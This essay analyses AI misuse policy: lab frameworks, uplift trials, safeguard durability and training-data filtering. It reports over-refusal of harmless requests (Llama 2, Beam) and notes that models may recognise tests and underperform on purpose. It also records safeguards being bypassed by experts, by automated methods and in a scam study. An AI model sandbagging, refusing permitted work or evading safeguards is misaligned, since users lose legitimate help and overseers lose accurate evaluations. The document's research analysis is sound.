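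The companies therefore behaved better than their frameworks required, at least this time. This is a reason to doubt that low framework scores translate directly into careless behaviour. Good conduct does not replace a commitment, though, because a company that pauses voluntarily may decide not to next time. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning, blamed culture and argued that the problem lies "deeper than specific rules or new laws", as quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Culture is hard to inspect from outside, so regulators have to rely on documents, tests and access to staff.

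### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its misuse classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous requests) and revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk as a result. Until Anthropic noticed the gap, an outsider scoring the company on whether it had such filters would have given it full marks.

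METR, the non-profit evaluator whose independence Sacks questioned, reviewed the misalignment section in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion about the risk as of July. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

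If a model is safe only because it can't do something dangerous, the next model may be able to do it. Safety would then depend on Anthropic's safeguards, which nobody has shown to be sufficient. The tests may also be getting less reliable. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's report acknowledged that models may recognise a test more often than researchers can detect and could deliberately underperform in one.

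As an auditor with access to the company, METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the 186-page public version. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is some of the most direct evidence available that publication isn't enough, since the public version alone would have given readers too favourable a view.

On the other hand, Anthropic gave METR that access voluntarily and let it publish an unfavourable review. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists other embarrassing disclosures in Anthropic's report, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. A company interested only in appearances would have left these out. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a trial assessment of agents used inside the companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report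 (February to March 2026)*. xAI, which received an F, was not among them, and a voluntary audit will usually miss the companies that most need one.

### Legitimate requests wrongly refused

Stronger safeguards can also stop people from doing harmless or useful things. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. The questions were meant to be tricky, so the rate in ordinary use would have been far lower, but this was a clear case of a developer reducing the risk of embarrassment by making its model less helpful to users.

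Newer safeguards can be more precise. When Anthropic tested filters called constitutional classifiers in early 2025, refusals in ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The filters increased the computing needed to run the model by about 24%. In *Claude Mythos* (2026), thezvi concluded from Anthropic's own documentation that Mythos refused harmful requests very well without many additional unnecessary refusals.

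An average like this can hide a heavy burden on a few people. The classifiers mainly screened for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. If 2% of requests concerned biology or chemistry and all the extra refusals fell on them, an overall rise of 0.38 percentage points would mean refusing another 19% of those requests. A vaccine researcher would notice the extra refusals, though most customers would see no change. Amodei has said that Anthropic's very aggressive filtering of biology requests is among the choices that cost the company most.

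Customers who are wrongly refused can complain or go to a competitor, but the victims of misuse are rarely customers. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to loosen a filter that annoys customers, and a weaker one to find out whether it stops dangerous users. To correct this, a regulator would need to know how often the filter blocks legitimate requests and how often it lets dangerous ones through, preferably broken down by profession and subject. Verified access for scientists could reduce the conflict between serving customers and preventing misuse, though checking credentials has a fixed cost too, and a researcher at a large university would pass more easily than one working alone.

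## Arguments over whether capability or alignment limits misuse

A filter that refuses a dangerous request prevents harm only if the person asking has no good alternative. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps. A developer creates an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, that use causes some initial harm, and wider damage follows. In the paper's example, a criminal has a model write spear-phishing messages (fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient), uses them to steal an arms manufacturer's files, and sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon described in them.

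Much of the dispute over AI restrictions is about what limits the damage from misuse. Some argue that capability does, because stronger models make greater harm possible however their developers train them. They conclude that governments should restrict the development or spread of these models. Others argue that alignment does, because models can already do harm unless they refuse. A third group argues that the damage depends on what else an attacker needs and how well prepared the victims are.

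### The case for restricting capability

Few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, and most of those who do lack the skill. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei warned that AI could remove this protection by giving a "disturbed loner" the skill of a PhD virologist, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*. The Aum Shinrikyo sect's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, and Amodei suggested that a "genius in everyone's pocket" could make deadlier attacks possible. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that biology worried Amodei most because an attack could be so destructive and is so hard to defend against.

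Limiting a model's abilities has an advantage over relying on refusals, because a thief who steals a model gets all its abilities and can train the refusals away, but can't steal an ability the model never had. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi applies the same reasoning to open-weight models, arguing that no law can both let people publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks.

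The main reply, which Narayanan and Kapoor also made to the licensing proposals, is that a given level of capability quickly becomes cheap. According to figures that Bernardi and colleagues cite, the computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that a government can influence the most advanced models by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but to keep a particular ability from terrorists, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, it has to watch more and more people as the ability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary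 soil contains traces of uranium.

That is a strong argument against trying to keep an ability scarce forever, but a weaker one against slowing frontier development. Developers of cheaper models often learn from leading models. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. If this is right, slower progress at the frontier would also delay the unguarded models that follow it.

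### The case for better refusals

Much of the knowledge that would help a bioterrorist would also help a vaccine researcher. Removing it from a model harms the researcher, while a model that can recognise dangerous requests could help the researcher and refuse the bioterrorist. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Amodei's opposition to a pause is compatible with the call for slower development if companies need time to build those safeguards.

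Bernardi and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on safeguards alone. Some developers release models without them, as Mistral did with some open-weight models so that users could test their own moderation. Small teams can cheaply remove many safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and other users get round them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. Models also leak, as Meta's Llama did online a week after Meta began giving researchers access to it. Some countries would probably not adopt a law requiring safeguards.

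Refusals can also hinder defenders. After the July attack by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face tried to use a leading commercial model in its response, but the model's safeguards interfered. It switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. If a company could find a substitute during a break-in, an attacker with weeks to prepare probably could too.

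### Whose wishes an aligned model follows

"Alignment" can mean different things in this argument. Suppose a customer asks a model for a phone script in which the caller poses as a bank's fraud department to get people's passwords. A model with only intent alignment, meaning that it does what its user wants, would write a good script and make the fraud easier.

A model aligned to its developer will refuse to help with fraud if the developer forbids it. This protects the public only as long as the developer wants to protect it. The developer could retrain the model to help with a political purge, a government could force the developer to do so, or a thief with a copy of the weights could take over the developer's role.

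A model that follows moral rules refuses harmful requests from both its user and its developer. Someone still has to choose the rules, and the model has to recognise when they apply. The developer can also remove the rules through further training unless someone else controls training. Developers train commercial models to be helpful and honest, which mostly serves the user, and also harmless, which sometimes means refusing the user.

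Alignment can limit misuse only if it goes beyond intent alignment, because a model that does exactly what every user wants would be the most useful one for criminals.

### How alignment could increase misuse

In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung develop this problem into an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical AI that is better than humans at practically all intellectual work. They think a milder form may already exist.

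One argument is that AGI could be dangerous whether or not it is aligned, but that catastrophic misuse seems to require alignment that works at least fairly well. An AGI whose goals differ from its designers' might try to take control from humanity, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal. An AGI that reliably pursues its operators' goals would instead give those operators enormous power. A would-be dictator could not carry out a long plan with a system that kept pursuing something else.

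But this doesn't follow from the meaning of alignment alone. A system is always aligned to the goals of some group, and the people most at risk are those outside it. If the group included every being whose interests matter morally, nobody would be outside. Safe alignment is therefore possible in principle, but this doesn't show how to build it, because members of such a large group want incompatible things.

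Alignment could also be partial, keeping an AGI from seizing power without making it obedient enough to carry out a complicated crime. Or it could be static, so that the AGI keeps the goals its operators had at one time. A dynamically aligned AGI changes its goals when its operators change theirs, which would make it more useful to someone who adopts a harmful aim later or has to revise a plan. But a statically aligned AGI may become misaligned when people's legitimate goals change.

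Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then examine current techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes the model a better source of dangerous instructions as well as useful ones. Training for harmlessness is supposed to offset this, but jailbreaks can defeat it and a little further training can undo it.

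Another technique, representation engineering, can make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power by changing its internal activity, but it can also make the model less honest. Even corrigibility, which lets people correct an AI system's goals, can help the wrong people redirect the system.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude from this that some influential alignment techniques probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they call the matter speculative and examine only a few techniques. They don't recommend giving up on alignment, because it may reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of misuse. They prefer research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when users try to manipulate it. They also favour measures that could reduce both risks, such as independent assessments before release and identity checks on customers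 who rent large amounts of computing power.

They compare against AI that has had no alignment training, which would be hard for anyone to use. But lawmakers usually choose between a helpful model with refusals and the same model without them, and adding refusals to an already helpful model doesn't make misuse easier. The argument applies better to publishing training methods or releasing weights, because someone who strips out the refusals also benefits from advances in making models helpful.

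A highly capable AI agent might resist misuse on its own if its developer gave it that goal. But few customers want an assistant that resists instructions, so companies have a commercial reason not to build one.

### The case for defences outside the model

One argument for relying on defences outside the model is that a model can lack the context to recognise misuse. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To avoid writing any such email, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all.

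The same problem arises with disinformation. According to research that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false material did. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later. Would-be bioterrorists would mostly ask about general biology, and would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to generate whatever the user's purpose.

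They therefore want most defences at the point of attack, where email scanners and lists of malicious websites stop phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. They also recommend monitoring accounts on hosted models. An analyst who can read hundreds of requests from one account, perhaps after an attack, has much more evidence of intent than is available to a filter checking a single request. Such monitoring is an advantage of closed models over open-weight ones.

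Bernardi and colleagues describe three points at which society can intervene after a capability has spread. In the spear-phishing example, the arms manufacturer could make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' contact details. It could reduce the chance of success by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. It could reduce the damage from a successful theft by keeping false documents on its servers, so the foreign state would not know which designs to trust.

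Kapoor and Narayanan extend the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Automated tools that anyone could download have for years found software flaws at a scale no human could match. They became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The transition was still painful. Fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites in the internet's early years, and many schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening synthetic DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which would help against attackers whether or not they used AI.

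*AI safety is sometimes a model property* disputes such a strong preference for defences outside the model. It argues that some measures work best in the model and others in the system around it, so blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This seems right even on Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, since they want models to refuse some requests.

A more serious objection is that stronger models may weaken the outside barriers. A lack of laboratory skill protects the public less if a model can coach a novice through each step, and less still if AI-controlled robots can do the work. Defenders may also be slower than attackers. The Indian Express reports that Amodei worries capable models could help turn viruses into pandemic weapons quickly, while defences would take years to build even in the best case.

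The balance can also change within a single field. In their essay on model properties, Narayanan and Kapoor cited work that found open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection, but substantial risk for sexual images made without the subject's consent. The cybersecurity finding predates Mythos, a model that Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* has "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

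### What refused users do next

The binding constraint on misuse is the factor whose change would alter the amount of harm most if the others stayed the same. Suppose 1,000 people try to use a closed model for the same harmful task. The model refuses 99% of them, and its help leads to success in 10% of the remaining cases, so ten people get help and one succeeds.

If the 990 refused users give up, the safeguard has prevented 99 of the 100 successes that would have occurred without it. But if they all turn to an unguarded model that succeeds 8% of the time, about 79 of them succeed, for a total of about 80. In general, the number of successes is

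$$H = N\,[(1-r)\,p + r\,s\,q]$$

where N is the number of attempts, r the share that the closed model refuses, p its success rate when it helps, s the share of refused users who switch, and q the success rate with the substitute. The table assumes that all refused users switch.

| Successes per 1,000 attempts | No useful substitute | Substitute succeeds 2% of the time | Substitute succeeds 8% of the time | Substitute succeeds 10% of the time |
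|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model refuses nobody | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Closed model refuses 99% | 1 | 21 | 80 | 100 |
| Closed model refuses everyone | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Closed model refuses 99%, and defences halve all success rates | 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

If the substitute model has an 8% success rate, making the closed model's refusals perfect would prevent only 0.2 further successes. Defences that halve every success rate would prevent 40, and eliminating the substitute would prevent 79. The substitute is then the main obstacle to preventing misuse, but nobody can eliminate a model that people have already downloaded, so better defences may be the most useful step still available.

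When there is no useful substitute for the closed model, its alignment keeps the harm low. If the model refused only 90% of requests, successes would rise from 1 to 10. A substitute is most likely to be missing just after a company develops an ability that no unguarded model has yet. That period may be short. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* cites a UK AI Security Institute study that found open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier in cybersecurity.

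The same formula also clarifies the argument for slowing the frontier. If a new closed model doubles its success rate to 20% and still refuses 99% of requests, total successes rise by one, to about 81. But if open-weight developers then catch up and double the substitute's rate to 16%, the total reaches about 160. Nearly all the added harm comes from the open-weight models, even though the closed model's safeguards did not weaken.

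Not every user who is refused will switch to another model. If only half do, the substitute, with its 8% success rate, produces about 40 successes instead of 79. Professional fraudsters have a good reason to find another model, but someone acting on impulse may give up, so even a safeguard that is easy to get round can prevent some harm.

Counting successes also treats every attack as equally bad. If each success with the closed model did 100 times as much damage as one with the 8% substitute, refusals would cut total damage by 98%, from 10,000 units to about 179, even though they cut the number of successes by only a fifth. The existence of weak substitutes is therefore a poor reason to relax safeguards against pandemic weapons, but a better reason to doubt that refusals can do much about phishing, where an older model may write an equally convincing email.

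How often models refuse harmful requests and how much they help attackers in practice are empirical questions. The refusal rate is easier to measure because testing it doesn't require anyone to carry out an attack.

### What each view implies for restrictions

If capability limits misuse, governments should control who can train or download models with dangerous abilities, and prevent their theft. Rules that apply only at public release would miss companies' internal use of models, which could be a source of some of the most serious future risks, according to Lawfare. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that lasting control would require licences for new models, restrictions on open weights and probably restrictions on paid access to capable models. Of the three views, this one therefore leads to the policies most likely to entrench large firms.

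Narayanan and Kapoor warned in an earlier essay in AI as Normal Technology that when thousands of applications depend on the same model, an attacker can exploit one flaw in all of them. A licensing system that left only two or three developers would make such attacks more likely.

A temporary restriction is easier to defend. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a frontier model first shows a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. During this period, defenders know what is coming and can prepare for it. Toner supports modest delays in making new abilities widely available, but doubts that this approach would protect people if several threats arrived at once or a powerful AI system escaped control.

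Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and the closed model behaves as before. An unguarded model matches it after six months, but defenders need twelve months to halve all success rates. Between those dates, attackers succeed 100 times a month. Delaying the unguarded model by six months would cut this to one a month and prevent 594 successes. A second six-month delay would prevent only 297, because defences would already have halved the success rates. The case for restricting a model therefore weakens as defences improve, so a law could make each restriction expire unless officials showed that defenders still needed time.

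If alignment is what limits misuse, development can continue as long as safeguards keep up. Rules requiring safeguards must then cover every model with the dangerous ability, because users refused by one model will go to the least guarded one. A law that applied only to the companies with the highest revenue could miss that model. Covering all these models equally would again favour closed models, which can rely on filters, unless the rules exempted models without dangerous abilities. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, calls open models without dangerous abilities a "public good".

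Amodei's June proposal combines the capability and alignment views. It calls for compulsory testing of models above a computing threshold and a power to block dangerous ones. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei compares this approach to aviation safety, but says tougher measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble material for nuclear weapons. His support for restrictions therefore depends on how capable models become, though he expects safeguards to control much of the present risk.

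If the limit on misuse lies outside the model, restrictions on development mostly gain time, and governments should spend more on defending likely targets. This approach is the least likely to entrench AI developers, but it moves some of the burden to other businesses. A small company that makes synthetic DNA would have to screen its orders, and the fixed cost of a screening system could put it at a disadvantage to a large supplier. A free public screening service would largely solve that problem.

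Governments have been slow to build such defences. Kapoor and Narayanan say this is because defences require legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can act against an AI company with one order. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which concerns open-weight models, argues that preparation should reinforce efforts to govern AI, not replace them. This is sensible for threats such as pandemics, where defences may take years to build. It is much less persuasive for phishing, because criminals already have models that can write the emails, and limiting the development of better models would do little about those.

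## Experiments on AI assistance and on safeguards

Applying the substitution arithmetic to a real threat requires knowing how much a model helps the people it doesn't refuse, and how hard it is to get past its refusals. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with AI than with the tools they already had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that in research on human performance, the word covers any measurable gain from AI, whatever the task. A typical trial compares volunteers given an AI model and the internet with volunteers given only the internet.

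### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

Early trials found little benefit from AI assistance. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild gain over using the internet alone, which was not statistically significant. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). As late as July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a human trial, which had 8 to 10 people in each group.

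Two larger trials used models from mid-2025 and reached very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems to solve at a computer, from multiple-choice questions about viruses to design tasks that could take 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also tried four of the problem sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the models' full performance.

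In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with or without AI in a real laboratory. They spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured how much the AI could help more than how well safeguards worked. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

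This result leaves open whether AI helped. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting success by about three quarters to more than doubling it. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

The partial results look better for AI. The AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological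 laboratory* (2025), based on a small pilot, had argued for measuring uplift step by step rather than with a single yes-or-no test.

Before the trial, there was reason to expect a larger effect from AI. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts in advance, who predicted that 12% of novices would finish without AI and 27% with it.

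One explanation for the result is that volunteers in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any AI model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice would have trouble noticing such mistakes.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, an Amazon-led study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had only the internet, a second also had an unreleased model, and a third wrote plans without the model and then revised them with its help. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. To count as material uplift, a gain had to be statistically significant, equal at least 10%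 of the grading scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. Only the gain for radiological plans met this standard, and biological plans showed the least uplift.

The trials measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang's fourfold gain. Zhang's volunteers answered questions one at a time, whereas Gupta's wrote whole plans, in which one bad step can ruin the rest. Gupta's standard was also strict enough to miss smaller gains. For example, the model improved the operational parts of revised chemical plans, such as avoiding the police, but not their science.

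Amazon then trained the model against the radiological uses and updated its content filter. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This trial comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of safeguards, because the researchers applied the same standard before and after adding them. It is good evidence that refusals can stop an ordinary volunteer, but weaker evidence that they can stop someone who sets out to defeat them.

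The models in Hong's and Zhang's trials are now about a year and a half old. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends a new round of trials every six months, because long studies can't keep up with model releases. GovAI also wants trials with experts, who could use good advice and catch bad advice. Anthropic judged in 2026 that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it didn't think the model had crossed its threshold for help with novel weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the novice trials don't contradict its judgement.

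### Hacking and fraud

In hacking, a model can carry out much of the attack itself, so a beginner's lack of skill matters less and studies of people are less informative. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, found signs that AI agents help beginners get started in hacking contests by giving them an overview and a structure to follow, but this was a case study without a control group. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed contestants who used an AI assistant for 24 hours and ran AI agents on the same problems. It therefore compared people using AI with AI alone, but did not include a comparison with people who had no AI.

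Tests of models working alone show that their hacking ability is growing very fast. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of every eight months three months earlier (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat both trends. Even at the 4.7-month rate, task length would grow about twelvefold in 17 months, so a hacking trial with mid-2025 models would be weak evidence about today's models.

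AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The length of tasks that frontier models can handle is doubling every 4.7 months, so models with that lag can handle tasks roughly 36% to 55% as long.

The British institute and its American counterpart then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network. TechInformed reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The later steps are harder, so the step counts understate the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models. The agencies still concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. This finding supports the capability view, but it also supports the case for outside defences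 because it applies only to weakly defended systems.

The controlled studies of fraud and persuasion are harder to apply to crime. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) rated AI-written phishing messages containing different amounts of detail about a workplace, and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. They knew the messages were simulated. The responses of people looking for fraud are a poor guide to how people treat their ordinary email, so the ratings can't be turned into a rate of successful attacks.

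*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared human and AI persuaders over 263 trials. Of the 141 people in the AI group, 66 were meant to face a human but were moved to the AI group because no partner turned up within three minutes. If people who joined at quiet times differed from the rest, that, rather than the AI, could explain some of the difference between the groups.

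### How long safeguards hold

Expert testers at AISI have found a way past the safeguards of every system they have examined, with methods that worked across a range of harmful requests. However, the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly. For biological misuse, AISI measured a 40-fold increase in this time between two models released six months apart.

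A 40-fold increase is impressive, but if an expert needed ten minutes to get past the older model's safeguards, the newer model's would take less than seven hours. The expert could do that in a day, then share the method with people who lack the skill. But seven hours of suspicious requests give a company more chances to notice and close the account. The figures are therefore more encouraging for hosted models that the company monitors than for downloaded ones.

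Hours of expert work may also become a worse measure of a safeguard's strength. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that defeats even the best-defended systems. If attackers can use software to search for weaknesses, a safeguard that takes an expert a full day to defeat may take them much less work.

Safeguards seem to have been a small obstacle in mid-2025. In Zhang's trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with possible harmful uses. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a seven-day study of romance scams in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o had to pose as human partners. Both models had safeguards requiring them to disclose that they were AI, but the researchers easily overrode these. Both results count against the view that refusals limited misuse at the time, though neither study tested the newest filters with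 an openly criminal request.

Anthropic's 2026 models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 allow a more direct comparison because they have the same weights, but Fable 5, the version for general release, has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where its safety classifiers don't intervene, and about as well as the less capable Opus 4.8 where they do. So even when a safeguard works, the user still has access to a weaker model.

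Fable 5 now passes blocked biology requests to Opus 5, a weaker model, according to Anthropic's account of the safeguards. The protection therefore depends on the weaker model as well as on the classifiers. If Anthropic keeps upgrading the replacement, a blocked user will get more help each year even if the classifiers never fail. Anthropic also acknowledges that the safeguards block some legitimate users' requests, which it accepted because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

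Refusals built into a model have a similar drawback. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that in the developer's own safety tests, Beam, a new language model, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but complied with only 81.5% of harmless ones. If harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by a hundred to one, such a model would turn away about 21 harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped. Test questions are usually harder to classify than ordinary ones, so the real ratio should be lower.

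### Removing dangerous material from training data

Someone who downloads a model can train away its refusals, so some developers try to keep models from learning dangerous material at all. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to teach the models this material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after the initial training.

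*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports the effects of removing material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. On a test of harmful knowledge, accuracy above random guessing fell by 33%, while the model kept its useful abilities. For example, if guessing would score 25% and the unfiltered model scored 55%, the filtered model would score 45%, so it would still have much of the harmful knowledge.

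Better filters may help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, and finds that the method can work despite labelling errors if the developer has enough computing power.

One main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use a fact it never learned if the user supplies it, for instance by connecting the model to a search tool. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats filtering as insufficient on its own, though still one of the most durable defences available.

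The other weakness is that users may be able to restore what the developer removed. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering worked well in open-weight protein models and left other abilities intact, but that further training might undo its effect. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that users can sometimes recover the excluded knowledge quickly. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them, because the missing data are often public.

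These findings conflict with *Deep Ignorance* less than they appear to. Models of proteins and genomes learn from biological sequences, and adding back a modest set of them may restore much of what is missing, whereas a language model probably has to relearn a whole subject. But frontier language models are hundreds of times larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*, and they may be able to infer some missing facts from the rest of their training data. The result is promising for small models, but it may not hold for large ones.

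### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried removal on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It took hacking material out of the training text and the environments where the model practised tasks, but kept general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot also tested a similar version without these measures, so readers can separate the effect of the removal from that of other changes since Kimi K3. The score for K3 comes from The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

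| Model | Score on Moonshot's hacking test | Share missed | Successes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 67% | 0.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% | 19% | 4.3 |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points. The removal cancelled 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Points near the top are harder to gain because a score can't exceed 100%, so the last column of the table is a fairer basis for comparison. General progress multiplied successes per failure by about 19, and the removal divided them by about 2.2. On a logarithmic scale, the removal cancelled about 27% of the progress. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) dates K3 to July, three months earlier. At that pace, the removal offset roughly two to four weeks of progress.

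The removal would matter more in a long attack. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the model succeeds at each one as often as it does on Moonshot's test. The unfiltered version would complete the attack 61% of the time and the released version 35%, so the removal would prevent more than two fifths of the successes. But K3 would complete it only 0.4% of the time. Moonshot's safeguard made a real difference, but growth in capability outweighed it.

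One reason is that Moonshot kept the coding skills, which customers want and hackers need. Material about making a pathogen is easier to separate from what most customers use, so removal may work better against biological weapons than against hacking. The test also didn't measure whether users could train the hacking skills back in. Anyone with enough computing power has been able to try this since the weights became public on November 4.

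Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A company can meet that aim while its models become more dangerous every few months, as long as closed models stay ahead. The British and American agencies already thought K3, at 33%, capable of attacking small companies. AISI has warned that open models' growing hacking ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reports.

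### Volunteers, stand-in tasks and unpublished results

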